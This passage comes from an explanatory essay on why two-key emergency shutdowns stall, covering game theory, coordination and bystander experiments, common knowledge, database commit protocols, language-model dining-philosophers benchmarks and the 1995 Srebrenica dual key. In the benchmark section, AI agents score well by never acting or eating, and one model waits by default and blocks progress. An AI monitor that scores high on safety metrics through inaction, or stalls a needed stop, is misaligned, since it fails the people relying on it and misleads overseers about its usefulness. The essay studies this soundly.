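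This can happen even under joint approval. Suppose the second monitor signs as soon as the first does. Neither then fears being the only one to sign, but going first may still be unpleasant, because managers will ask about the first name on the order. Let c now be the loss from going first, and let d be each monitor's loss per hour of delay.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each monitor signs at a constant rate of λ per hour, if the other has not already done so. Waiting for another short time h costs a monitor dh. It also brings a chance of λh that the other signs in the meantime, which saves the monitor c. For it to be willing either to sign now or to wait, these must balance:

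dh = λhc, so λ = d/c

Because either monitor can end the wait, it ends at a rate of 2λ, and the mean delay is

1/(2λ) = c/(2d)

If c = 2 and d = 0.5, each monitor signs at a rate of 0.25 per hour, so the plant runs for another two hours on average, and for more than four hours 14% of the time. Each monitor expects to lose 1 from the delay and 1 from its even chance of having to sign first, for a total of 2, the same as it would lose by signing immediately.

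The company may lose far more, because d measures only what the delay costs each monitor. If a leak costs the company 50 an hour, the average wait costs it 100, while the monitors are waiting to settle which of them will bear a cost of 2. If the monitors themselves were in danger and d were 20, the average wait would be three minutes. Long waits are therefore most likely when the danger seems tolerable to the monitors, such as when a leak is slow or the people at risk live downwind.

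Under single approval, where any one signature is enough, the mean delay with n monitors is (n − 1)c/(nd). With these numbers, it rises from two hours with two monitors to 3.2 hours with five.

Biologists call this a *war of attrition*, from the work of John Maynard Smith. Two animals contest a prize, both lose something by waiting, and the one that holds out longer wins. For the monitors, the prize is not having to go first. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, applied the idea to jobs that benefit everyone but need only one person to do them. In their model, everyone benefits equally, but the job would be a greater burden for some people than others, and each person knows only how great their own burden would be.

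This changes the wait at the plant. Suppose each monitor's cost of going first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, so that the average is still 2, and d is still 0.5. In the symmetric equilibrium, a monitor with cost x signs after

(1/d) × [−x − 4 ln(1 − x/4)] hours

A monitor waits about 18 minutes if the burden of going first is 1, about an hour and a half if it is 2, and about five hours if it is 3. The monitor with the smallest burden goes first, and the mean delay falls from two hours to one hour and 20 minutes. The delay now serves some purpose because it gives the job to that monitor, although a short conversation might have done the same.

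A war of attrition like this also has lopsided equilibria. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) finds that with private information there is generally a continuous range of them, even when nothing visible distinguishes the contestants. For instance, if both monitors expect the supervisor to hold out, the engineer will tend to give in sooner, which gives the supervisor good reason to hold out. In the simple version with known costs, there is no wait if both expect the engineer to sign immediately. Morath (2011) emphasises that a time limit can also change how efficiently the group finds its volunteer.

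### Large groups and pairs in the laboratory

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known test of this kind of coordination in 1990. Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking. In each round, a student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort (Crawford 1991, *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*).

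The result depended on the least willing member, as it does when every monitor must turn a key. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Choosing 7 instead of 1 could therefore gain a student 60 cents or lose them 60 cents. For 7 to be the better choice in a group of 15, a student would need to be about 95% sure that each of the others would choose it, assuming that they chose independently and picked either 1 or 7.

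The students' first choices varied widely, and the minimum fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% were choosing the lowest level. In some sessions, the experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk even if others chose lower. In the first round without the cost, 84% chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. When the cost returned, cooperation collapsed again despite this recent success, and within five rounds 84% were choosing the lowest level.

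Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments, report that when pairs played the same game, those who stayed together managed to coordinate on the best outcome, while students with a new partner each round did not. Risk dominance doesn't explain the fixed pairs' success, because the possible gain and loss were equal, so for two players it favours neither extreme. Crawford suggests that members of fixed pairs may have chosen partly to influence what their partner did next, which students in the other versions did not appear to do. This is a reason to doubt a roster that pairs different key-holders on every shift.

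In *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Carlsson and Ganslandt (1998) add small disturbances to these games, which leaves each game with a single solution. They report that their results agree with the 1990 findings. Several other experimenters, using the same payoffs and groups of 6 to 14 people, also saw the minimum collapse.

A second well-known experiment, by Russell Cooper and three colleagues in 1992, is even closer to the two-key game. Two players each chose between a safe option worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Compared with the safe option, the risky one could gain a player 200 points or lose 800, so it was worth choosing only if the player was at least 80% sure that the other would choose it too. Players who could not communicate usually failed to coordinate on the risky option, but letting both send messages eliminated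 the problem.

Devetag and Ortmann think these two studies gave too gloomy a picture and conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, inside and outside the laboratory. In other experiments, groups did better when the best outcome paid more, when effort cost less, or when they had more rounds and a finer choice of effort levels. Some of this should reassure a plant owner, since b may well be much larger than c. But monitors get no practice rounds in an emergency, and the cautious first choices in the 1990 experiment would have been enough to prevent a stop that needed everyone.

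### Bystanders

In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in separate rooms talk about college life over an intercom. One participant, actually a recorded voice, then seemed to have a severe seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only person listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Average response times in the three groups were 52, 93 and 166 seconds. Darley and Latané attributed this to *diffusion of responsibility*, the feeling that the duty to act is spread over everyone present. Diekmann linked his model to their work.

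Individuals in their data acted less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But the data don't match its other predictions, that a lone witness always acts and that the risk of inaction then grows with the group. If listeners had chosen independently at the observed rates, the chance that nobody helped in time would have been 15% with one listener, 14% with two and 16% with five.

In another experiment from the same year, Latané and Darley let smoke flow into a room where students were filling in forms. When a student was alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the figure would have been 98%. The students could see each other staying calm and may have concluded from this that the smoke was harmless. Similarly, two monitors in the same control room could each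 start out thinking that the plant should stop, see the other do nothing, and begin to doubt their own gauges.

Studies outside the laboratory have given more encouraging results. In a 1969 study by Irving Piliavin and colleagues, a man with a cane collapsed in New York subway carriages. Passengers helped without prompting in 62 of 65 trials, and help did not come more slowly when there were more of them. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the presence of others discouraged helping less when the emergency was dangerous. A 2020 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues covered 219 public conflicts recorded by security cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

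These field studies are encouraging for single approval because they measure whether anyone helps, but a two-key rule needs everyone to act. If two monitors each acted 62% of the time, like the students who thought one other person was listening, at least one would act in 86% of emergencies, but both would act in only 38%. Key-holders may well act more often than those students, since neither can stop the plant alone and so each has less reason to leave the job to the other. But each would have to act about 93% of the time for both to act in 86% of emergencies.

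## Why messages may not end the wait: common knowledge and deadlock

If each monitor is afraid of signing alone, letting them talk may help. In the experiment by Cooper and his colleagues, messages always arrived, and players who could both send them no longer failed to coordinate. But suppose the supervisor and the engineer work in separate buildings, and their radio sometimes drops a message without warning. Each may then doubt whether the other has heard. A confirmation reassures the person who receives it, but the person who sent it may then doubt whether it arrived.

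### Two generals and a messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray described this difficulty in 1978 as a military puzzle, the *coordinated-attack problem*, which Halpern and Moses (1990) retell in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

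On this particular night, the messenger gets through every time:

1. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". He can't tell whether it has arrived, and B won't attack without it, so A is not yet willing to attack.
2. B receives the message and sends a confirmation. B can't tell whether the confirmation has arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it, so B is not yet willing to attack.
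3. A receives the confirmation and confirms it in turn. Now A can't tell whether B knows that the confirmation arrived, and the doubt is back where it started.

Further trips don't help, however many there are. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after a certain number of delivered messages. Whoever sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had not. Since neither general ever attacks alone under the plan, the other must also attack even if the last message doesn't arrive. The plan would therefore work without that message. By the same argument, it would work without the next-to-last message, and so on until none are left. But with no messages, B doesn't know there is a plan, so no such plan can exist.

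The supervisor and the engineer are in the same position as the generals if neither will turn a key without being certain that the other will. The problem remains even if a signature on a shutdown order stays valid for hours. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals never attack even if the plan only has to guarantee that, once one attacks, the other eventually will too.

### Common knowledge

What the generals lack is *common knowledge* of the attack. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E stands for "everyone knows that", a fact φ is common knowledge when all of these hold:

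Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ, …

A well-known puzzle shows why the extra levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks them repeatedly whether they can prove their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known that he was muddy, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes.

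Without their father's announcement that somebody was muddy, Alice and Bob would have kept answering no forever, even though both could already see that it was true. Alice didn't know that Bob knew, because she might have been clean, and then Bob would have seen no mud. Telling each child privately would not have helped. Two monitors who have each seen an alarm in a separate room are in the same position as the children before the announcement.

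Halpern and Moses prove that the generals can attack under a correct plan only if the attack is common knowledge, meaning that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one of these levels, and they prove that messages that may get lost can never create common knowledge.

Even messages that always arrive may not create common knowledge. Suppose every message takes either no time or exactly one minute, and the supervisor sends an alarm that doesn't state the time. He must wait a minute to be sure that the engineer has it. She doesn't know how long it took, so she must wait a minute after receiving it to be sure that he is sure. Each further level of knowledge takes more time, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the alarm never becomes common knowledge. If the alarm states when he sent it and both have the same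 clock, it becomes common knowledge one minute after that time.

The table summarises what the monitors can guarantee with different kinds of message.

| Messages between the monitors | What a plan can guarantee |
|---|---|
| May get lost | No joint action, unless both would have acted without any messages |
| Always arrive, but may take any length of time | If one acts, the other eventually will |
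| Always arrive within a known time | Both act within that time of each other |
| Always arrive within a known time, and the monitors share a clock | Both act at the same moment |

If signatures remain valid, the monitors need only the guarantee in the second row, but the eventual stop may come too late to prevent the explosion.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) replaces the generals' demand for certainty, which may seem unreasonable, with gains and losses for the players to weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through the argument, which also applies to the plant.

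Suppose 1% of cases are dangerous, as in the running example, but the supervisor's gauge is now always right. When there is danger, his computer automatically emails the engineer's. Her computer confirms, his confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each monitor then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to turn their key. If there is danger, each gains b if both turn their keys, and a monitor who turns a key alone loses c. Turning a key at a safe plant only does harm. Let b be 10 and c be 15, so that a monitor should turn a key only if at least 60% sure that the other will.

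- *The engineer's screen shows 0.* Either the plant is safe or the first message got lost. The chance of danger is about 1 in 10,000, so she waits.
- *The supervisor's screen shows 1.* He knows that there is danger but has received no confirmation. Either his message got lost (1%), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99%). There is thus a 50.3% chance that her screen shows 0, in which case she waits. He can be at most 49.7% sure that she will turn her key, so he waits too.
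- *The engineer's screen shows 1.* She knows that there is danger. There is a 50.3% chance that her confirmation got lost and his screen shows 1, in which case he waits. So she waits.

The same reasoning applies to every higher number of messages. When there is a danger, the two computers send 100 messages on average before one gets lost, yet neither monitor turns a key. If the danger were common knowledge, it would be an equilibrium for both monitors to turn their keys.

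Rubinstein presents the example as a paradox because even a very long chain of "he knows that she knows" leads to different behaviour from common knowledge. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

The paradox threatens the plant less than it seems to, because it depends on how much a monitor loses by acting alone. With b = 10 and c = 2, as in the earlier payoff game, a monitor needs to be only one-sixth sure that the other will act. A supervisor whose screen shows 1 is 49.7% sure that the engineer has his message, which is more than enough. It is then an equilibrium for both to turn their keys as soon as they know of the danger, and the stop fails only if the first message gets lost. As with risk dominance, the monitors are certain to wait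 only if c is about as large as b or larger.

The argument also holds only if each monitor is sure that the other will follow it. Suppose again that c = 15 and the engineer's screen shows 1. She thinks the supervisor would certainly turn his key if his screen showed 2, and that there is a one in four chance he would turn it anyway if his screen showed 1. This makes her 62% sure that he will act, so she turns her key. If he knows this, he can safely turn his whenever his screen shows 2 or more, and the plant stops in 98% of dangers.

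### Acting on less than certainty

Halpern and Moses acknowledge that people and computers coordinate every day over unreliable channels. They note that, given suitable assumptions about how likely messages are to arrive, a plan can make it highly probable that if one general attacks, the other will too. For example, general A could send three messengers by different routes and attack at dawn without waiting for a reply, while general B attacks if any of them arrives. If each messenger has a 90% chance of getting through, A attacks alone one time in a thousand.

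This works because A accepts a small risk. If he had to receive a confirmation before attacking, B would again be unsure whether it had arrived. Sending extra copies makes it more likely that the other party has heard, but only if the copies don't all fail for the same reason, as three emails sent through one broken server would.

A monitor can accept the risk of acting alone more easily than a general can, because the general may lose his division, while the monitor would only be embarrassed.

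It also helps if both monitors get the news from the same source. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes Rubinstein's game by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way. They can then coordinate on the risky option if the chance of a message failing is below a threshold that depends on the payoffs. At the plant, a central computer might send the alarm separately to each building. A monitor who sees it knows there is danger and that the other has probably seen it too. With b = 10 and c = 15, both can turn their keys on seeing the alarm if each message has less than a 40% chance of failing. If that chance is 1%, the plant stops in 98% of dangers, whereas the chain of emails never produced a stop.

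A single large display in a shared control room is better still, because each monitor can see that the other is looking at it. A live call has a similar advantage, since each monitor hears the other answer and both soon notice if the line drops. The monitors can also tell each other what they intend to do. In the payoff game, a promise to approve is believable because a monitor who plans to wait gets nothing whatever the other does, so gains nothing by lying.

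Halpern and Moses note that, strictly speaking, even people in the same room can't acquire common knowledge of anything new, because they don't all take it in at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses consider it safe for people to act as if they had common knowledge when nothing that happens later could reveal that they didn't. For two people turning keys on the count of three, a fraction of a second will rarely matter.

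### Deadlock and its four conditions

Even a perfect telephone line won't end a deadlock, such as when the supervisor and the engineer are each forbidden to sign until the other has.

Back's *Deadlock* applies the term to computing threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) that are stuck waiting for one another. The classic analysis, *System Deadlocks* by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), gives four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. In a deadlock, for example, one program might have the printer and need a certain file, while another has the file and needs the printer.

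| Condition | Two programs | Two monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one program at a time can use the printer or the file | Only the engineer can give the engineer's approval, and only the supervisor can give his |
| Hold and wait | Each keeps what it has while waiting for the rest | Each withholds approval while waiting for the other's |
| No preemption | Nobody can take the printer or the file away from a program | Nobody can sign for a monitor or overrule one |
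| Circular wait | Each waits for what the other has | Each waits for the other's approval |

The circular wait and the lack of preemption carry over well to the monitors, but mutual exclusion doesn't. Only one program can use a printer at a time, while any number of people can rely on the engineer's signature at once, and she loses nothing by giving it. She also doesn't hold the signature in quite the way a program holds a printer, because it doesn't exist until she writes it. Back's definition fits the monitors better because it covers waiting for an event as well as for a resource.

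These differences affect the remedies. A system can prevent deadlock between programs by making each one request everything it needs at once, or by making a program that can't get something release everything it has. The engineer has nothing to release, so the plant has to change the rule that makes each signature depend on the other, for example by deciding in advance who signs first.

The translation also fails if the engineer merely prefers to see the supervisor's signature before giving her own. This is mutual waiting, which a reassuring phone call may end.

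Messages can at least reveal a deadlock. The supervisor knows that he is waiting for the engineer, and she knows that she is waiting for him, but neither may realise that the other is waiting too. The deadlock is then what Halpern and Moses call *distributed knowledge*, a fact that someone who knew everything the group's members know would know, even if no member does. Talking would tell both that they are stuck, but somebody would still have to change or waive the rule.

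### Safety, liveness and two-phase commit

Computer scientists distinguish between *safety*, the requirement that a system never does anything wrong, and *liveness*, the requirement that it eventually does something. For the generals, safety means that neither ever attacks alone, and liveness means that they eventually attack. Halpern and Moses conclude that any correct plan for the generals guarantees that neither ever attacks, so it satisfies safety but not liveness.

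These terms can mislead when the action is an emergency stop. If the requirement is that the plant never stops without two approvals, a rule can satisfy safety in this technical sense and still let the plant burn down. For the people living nearby, safety in the ordinary sense depends on liveness, and on the stop happening soon enough.

Databases face the same conflict. Suppose a customer transfers money between two banks, so that one must subtract an amount and the other add it. Either both must do their part, or neither. A common method is *two-phase commit*, in which a third computer, the coordinator, runs a vote. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes the steps:

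1. The coordinator asks each bank whether it can carry out its part.
2. Each bank votes. A bank that votes yes can't take its vote back and enters a "prepared" state.
3. If both vote yes, the coordinator tells both to commit, which means to carry out the transfer. If either votes no, it tells both to abort.

Under this joint-approval rule, the money stays put by default. Suppose a bank votes yes, and the coordinator fails before telling it the result. The bank can't commit, because the other bank may have voted no. It can't abort either, because the coordinator may already have told the other bank to commit. Asking the other bank helps if that bank voted no or has heard the result. If it is also waiting, the money remains locked until the coordinator recovers. The transfer stalls, although this isn't strictly deadlock, because the coordinator has failed and isn't waiting for anyone.

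Two-phase commit therefore gives up liveness to protect safety. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes one way to reduce this loss, three-phase commit, in which the coordinator first announces that it is about to commit and collects acknowledgements. If the coordinator crashes before it has them all, the computers always abort, and if it has them all, they always commit. But if a network fault divides the computers into two groups, one group may commit while the other aborts.

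In *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, Gray and Lamport replace the single coordinator with 2F + 1 coordinators, so that the vote can finish as long as F + 1 are working. With three coordinators, one can fail without holding up the transfer. This requires more messages. Two-phase commit is the special case where F is zero.

A plant that collects its two signatures through a single computer has the same weak point. If that computer crashes after both monitors have approved, neither can tell whether the shutdown has begun. A bank that hears nothing before it has voted can abort the transfer, and the customer can try again later, but aborting the shutdown leaves a possible danger in place.

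### Language models at the dining table

AI agents that share files or tools can also block one another. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, February 2026) tested this with the *dining philosophers*, a 1960s puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

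In each episode, copies of one language model played all five philosophers. At each step, a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, release any forks it held, or wait. In one version they all acted at once, and in the other they took turns and could see what the previous philosopher had done. Episodes lasted up to 30 steps. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in deadlock when the philosophers couldn't communicate.

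| Player | All acting at once | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% |

When all five acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than players choosing at random, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Random players avoid deadlock fairly well because they rarely all do the same thing, whereas copies of one model tend to act alike.

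The benchmark's definition of deadlock is broader than Coffman and colleagues'. It counts an episode as a deadlock as soon as all the forks are taken and nobody has two, even though a philosopher could still put one down at the next step. It also counts episodes that run out of time.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 did poorly when taking turns because they ran out of time. Waiting made up about 36% of Claude's actions in deadlocked episodes, compared with 11% of Gemini's in successful ones. Claude's philosophers alternated between waiting and useless attempts to take a fork, and never released one. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that a prompt discouraging waiting would probably help, but they didn't test one.

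They did test several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer when all acted at once.

| Change | Deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| A fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0% |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 0% |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% |
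| Memory of the last five steps | 90% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

Under the fixed rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and whoever doesn't get it waits without holding a fork, which leaves the other fork they need available to somebody else.

Every message in the benchmark arrived, so the philosophers didn't face the generals' problem, which no number of messages can solve. They had to settle who would do what, and three rounds of messages were enough. In a single round, they could announce their plans but couldn't revise them after hearing the others'. Three rounds let them do so, although Gemini's philosophers still followed their stated plans only 76% of the time. Three rounds also required four to five times as many calls to the model, while the fixed rule added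 only a paragraph to the prompt.

Each figure in these small experiments comes from 20 or 30 episodes, and zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Most of the changes were tested on Gemini alone, and newer models have since superseded all five in the study.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (June 2026). With five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. These figures don't show whether models are improving, because, unlike in the earlier tests, the philosophers took turns in a random order and episodes lasted only five rounds.

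The follow-up's main finding was that agents could score well on safety even when there was no liveness. Its reward gave 1 point for avoiding deadlock and up to 0.5 for meals, with small deductions for unequal meals and idling. Mistral-Small 24B averaged 0.827 without eating a single meal. It avoided deadlock in 25 of 30 episodes, which was worth 0.833, and lost 0.006 for idling. GPT-5.4, which did eat, scored 0.454. Another model, whose output the software couldn't read as actions, scored 1.0. A company would make the same mistake if it judged its monitors only by how rarely they stopped a safe plant, since a pair that never approved anything would get the best score.

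Neither study shows how language models would behave as monitors with two keys. The philosophers compete for forks and get stuck when they all do the same thing. Two monitors at a dangerous plant have nothing to compete for and need to act together, so the similarity between copies of a model that hurt the philosophers could help them. Claude's habit of waiting is more worrying, because a monitor that waits by default blocks the stop. But the philosophers didn't have to judge whether anything was dangerous, and none of them risked blame for acting first.

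## The dual key over Bosnia, 1993 to 1995

The United Nations and NATO shared a real two-key rule over a protective act, unlike the invented supervisor and engineer. War broke out in Bosnia in 1992 as Yugoslavia fell apart. The UN sent a lightly armed peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, and in 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica, Sarajevo and four other besieged towns "safe areas". The peacekeepers were too weak to defend them against the Bosnian Serb army. NATO aircraft could attack the besiegers only if both organisations approved, so the default was not to bomb.

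In July 1995, the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica while Dutch peacekeepers there were asking for air support. Its soldiers then murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys, and an international tribunal has ruled that this was genocide. The United Nations' *Srebrenica Report* (1999) reconstructs the requests from messages filed at the time and from later interviews. Officers made many decisions by telephone and left no written record, so some details are uncertain.

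### Who held the keys

In early August 1993, Serb troops on Mount Igman were about to cut the last government-held road out of Sarajevo. NATO prepared to bomb them, and some of its members wanted to strike at times and places of NATO's choosing. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, objected that he was responsible for the peacekeepers' safety. On 9 August, NATO's council approved an arrangement that met his objection. He would authorise the first use of air power. An air strike would then need the agreement of both the UN force commander and NATO's southern commander, each of whom needed authority from his own superiors.

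Boutros-Ghali also insisted on distinguishing between two kinds of air attack. *Close air support* was a limited, defensive measure to protect peacekeepers under immediate attack. *Air strikes* were offensive and could hit targets far from the fighting for a wider military or political aim.

By 1995, the two had different chains of approval. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rift Opens Over Bosnia Air Strikes*, Boutros-Ghali kept the decision on air strikes for himself but had delegated close air support to Yasushi Akashi, his special representative in the region. A request for close air support at Srebrenica started with the commander of the Dutch battalion. It then went through these hands:

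1. the sector headquarters in Tuzla
2. UNPROFOR's headquarters in Sarajevo
3. the force commander, the French general Bernard Janvier, in Zagreb
4. Akashi, who held the UN key
5. NATO, which held the other

So the "dual key" required five approvals, and a refusal by any of the first four could stop a request before it reached NATO.

The UN and NATO had tried to speed up the arrangement. In an understanding announced by NATO in October 1994, they kept the dual key but promised timely air strikes, normally against several targets at once and without tactical warning. But from late May 1995, according to the writer Florence Hartmann, quoted in the FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone*, UN commanders could only recommend air strikes, and the UN's political leaders had the power to authorise them.

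The threat of bombing could work even with two keys. Within a week of the August 1993 arrangement, the Serbs agreed to pull back from Mount Igman, and UNPROFOR's officers thought the threat was part of the reason. After a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market in February 1994, Boutros-Ghali asked NATO to authorise air strikes. NATO set a deadline, and many of the heavy weapons around the city were withdrawn or put under UN control without a strike.

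### Five days of requests

The Serbs attacked Srebrenica early on 6 July 1995. By early afternoon, a tank was firing directly at a Dutch observation post, and the battalion's commander, Thom Karremans, asked for close air support. Headquarters in Tuzla approved the request. In Sarajevo, UNPROFOR's chief of staff discouraged it because he understood Janvier's policy as allowing air power only as a last resort, and he didn't think things had reached that point. Staff officers in Zagreb apparently agreed with him.

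Karremans asked again on 8 July, when the same post came under heavier fire. The chief of staff again discouraged the request and preferred to withdraw the crew. Officers in Sarajevo and Zagreb believed that the Serbs wanted only some high ground in the south of the enclave. Serb soldiers walked into the post at 2:26 pm. As its crew drove away, one of three Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) fighters blocking the road shot a Dutch soldier dead. On their way back, the crew of the next post to fall saw more armed Bosniaks and chose to go with the Serbs instead.

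By the evening of 9 July, the Serbs held 30 Dutch soldiers. Bombing was now more dangerous for the UN than it had been three days earlier, which made the next decision harder.

Neither Akashi nor Janvier had yet decided anything. On 8 July they met with Boutros-Ghali in Geneva, where nobody discussed the attack. They learned by telephone the next morning how serious it was. When Akashi returned to Zagreb, an aide told him that no request for close air support had arrived there. The United Nations report calls this technically true, because officers in Sarajevo had turned the requests down.

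That evening, Akashi and Janvier ordered the Dutch to block the roads into the town and warned the Serbs that NATO would attack them if they attacked this blocking position. UNPROFOR's acting commander sent Zagreb a written request for the NATO attack, to be used if the Serbs did so. But Karremans had now changed his mind, because he feared that the Serbs would answer an air attack with artillery that NATO could not silence all at once.

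At about 6:30 pm on 10 July, Serb infantry appeared on the heights above the town. Karremans asked for air support, and this time the headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo both approved. Aircraft could be ready within an hour. In Zagreb, Janvier told his staff that there were no targets, but one of them replied that they had identified two tanks and some artillery. Janvier had his chief of staff ask the Dutch defence minister for his government's view. The minister replied that it would accept whatever Janvier decided, even if the Serbs took revenge on their Dutch prisoners.

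After 9:30 pm, when the fighting had reportedly stopped, Karremans sent word that air support would not be useful then but that he wanted it ready at six the next morning. Janvier decided to wait. The request had been under consideration for more than three hours. He explained that it was dark and that Dutch infantry were better placed than aircraft to stop Serb infantry. The point about infantry also appears in a UN cable published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University.

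The following morning went as follows.

| 11 July | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 4:00 am | Tuzla tells the battalion that NATO planes will be over their targets at 6:50 |
| 6:00 am | NATO aircraft are in the air, waiting for a call |
| 7:00 am | Dutch soldiers are in their bunkers, expecting air strikes |
| 7:45 am | The battalion learns that no strikes are coming and apparently sends a request for close air support |
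| about 10:00 am | A request reaches Sarajevo, where officers ask for more targets |
| 10:45 am | Sarajevo has the full information and forwards it to Zagreb |
| about 11:00 am | Serb tanks resume the attack |
| noon | Janvier advises Akashi to approve |
| 12:17 pm | Akashi approves |
| 2:07 pm | A Serb flag flies over a bakery in the town |
| about 2:40 pm | Two aircraft drop two bombs |

Akashi gave his approval four and a half hours after the first request of the morning, and the bombs fell almost seven hours after that request. Accounts conflict on what delayed the request between Srebrenica and Sarajevo. A staff officer in Tuzla may have found it incomplete or on the wrong form, or the fax lines may have been down. The paperwork did not hold up Akashi and Janvier, because they had received the form they finally signed on 9 July. They had been waiting only for updated targets and for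 news that the Serbs had ignored the warning.

### Disagreement, waiting or deadlock?

On the morning of 11 July, the battalion was waiting for aircraft while headquarters was waiting for the battalion to report an attack. They had different ideas of what they had agreed, and neither knew it. This was a misunderstanding rather than a deadlock, since no rule stopped the battalion from reporting first, and a telephone call cleared it up.

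The Serbs did not attack during those hours, so the confusion might have done no harm if the planes could have stayed in the air. But they had been flying since six and had to return to Italy for fuel. When the tanks started firing at eleven, NATO did not expect to have aircraft available again until about two.

Mutual waiting explains less, because NATO does not seem to have held back. It had aircraft available from the morning of 10 July, and the UN's chronology contains no case of NATO refusing a request from Srebrenica. According to the United Nations report, the UN's own chain of command refused requests at least three and possibly five times before the town fell.

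The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015) reports that former decision-makers who met in The Hague twenty years later agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response. At Srebrenica, though, the UN key was the cumbersome part, and removing NATO's key would not have changed any of the refusals.

Some of the disagreement was about facts, such as how far the Serbs meant to go. UN military observers in the region came closest to the truth on 9 July, when they reported that the Serbs might be widening their aims because the UN had hardly responded. Serb documents that emerged later appear to confirm that the attack began with limited objectives, and that the Serbs decided to take the whole enclave only after advancing more easily than they had expected. In August 1995, General Milan Gvero told the Bosnian Serb assembly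 that his side had entered the town only because it judged that the world would not react immediately.

At Srebrenica, unlike in the running example, the monitors' decisions affected how dangerous the situation was. The attacker was watching the monitors and took each refusal as a sign that it was safe to go further, so a miss on 6 July made the danger greater by 8 July.

### What a better procedure could have fixed

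A better procedure could have removed the confusion over forms, faxes and targets. If Akashi had authorised close air support in advance, to begin as soon as the Serbs attacked the blocking position, and NATO had kept aircraft overhead in relays, the planes might have struck soon after eleven instead of at 2:40. It is unclear whether earlier strikes would have saved the town. When the planes came, some could not find targets.

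It could also have prevented a staff officer from rejecting a request that the key-holder never saw. If the rules had required Sarajevo to forward every request, with any objection attached, Akashi and Janvier would have known on 6 July that the battalion wanted help, and the Security Council might have known too. Council members asked on 10 July for a chronology of requests and got no clear answer, because nobody at UN headquarters seems to have known of the refusals.

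But knowing about the requests might not have changed the decision. The chief of staff was applying Janvier's policy as he understood it, and on 10 July Janvier himself declined to act even though he had a formal request and available aircraft, and a warning had been ignored.

No procedure could have solved the problem of the hostages. After the two bombs fell, the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and to shell the town and the compound where thousands of civilians had gathered. The Dutch defence minister had been ready to accept such risks the evening before, but he now telephoned Akashi and asked him to stop the attack because Serb soldiers were too close to Dutch ones. Akashi felt that he had no choice, and NATO broke off the attack. Air attacks needed the approval of both the UN and NATO, so the Serbs could stop them by threatening the UN's peacekeepers, even though they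 could not easily threaten NATO's pilots.

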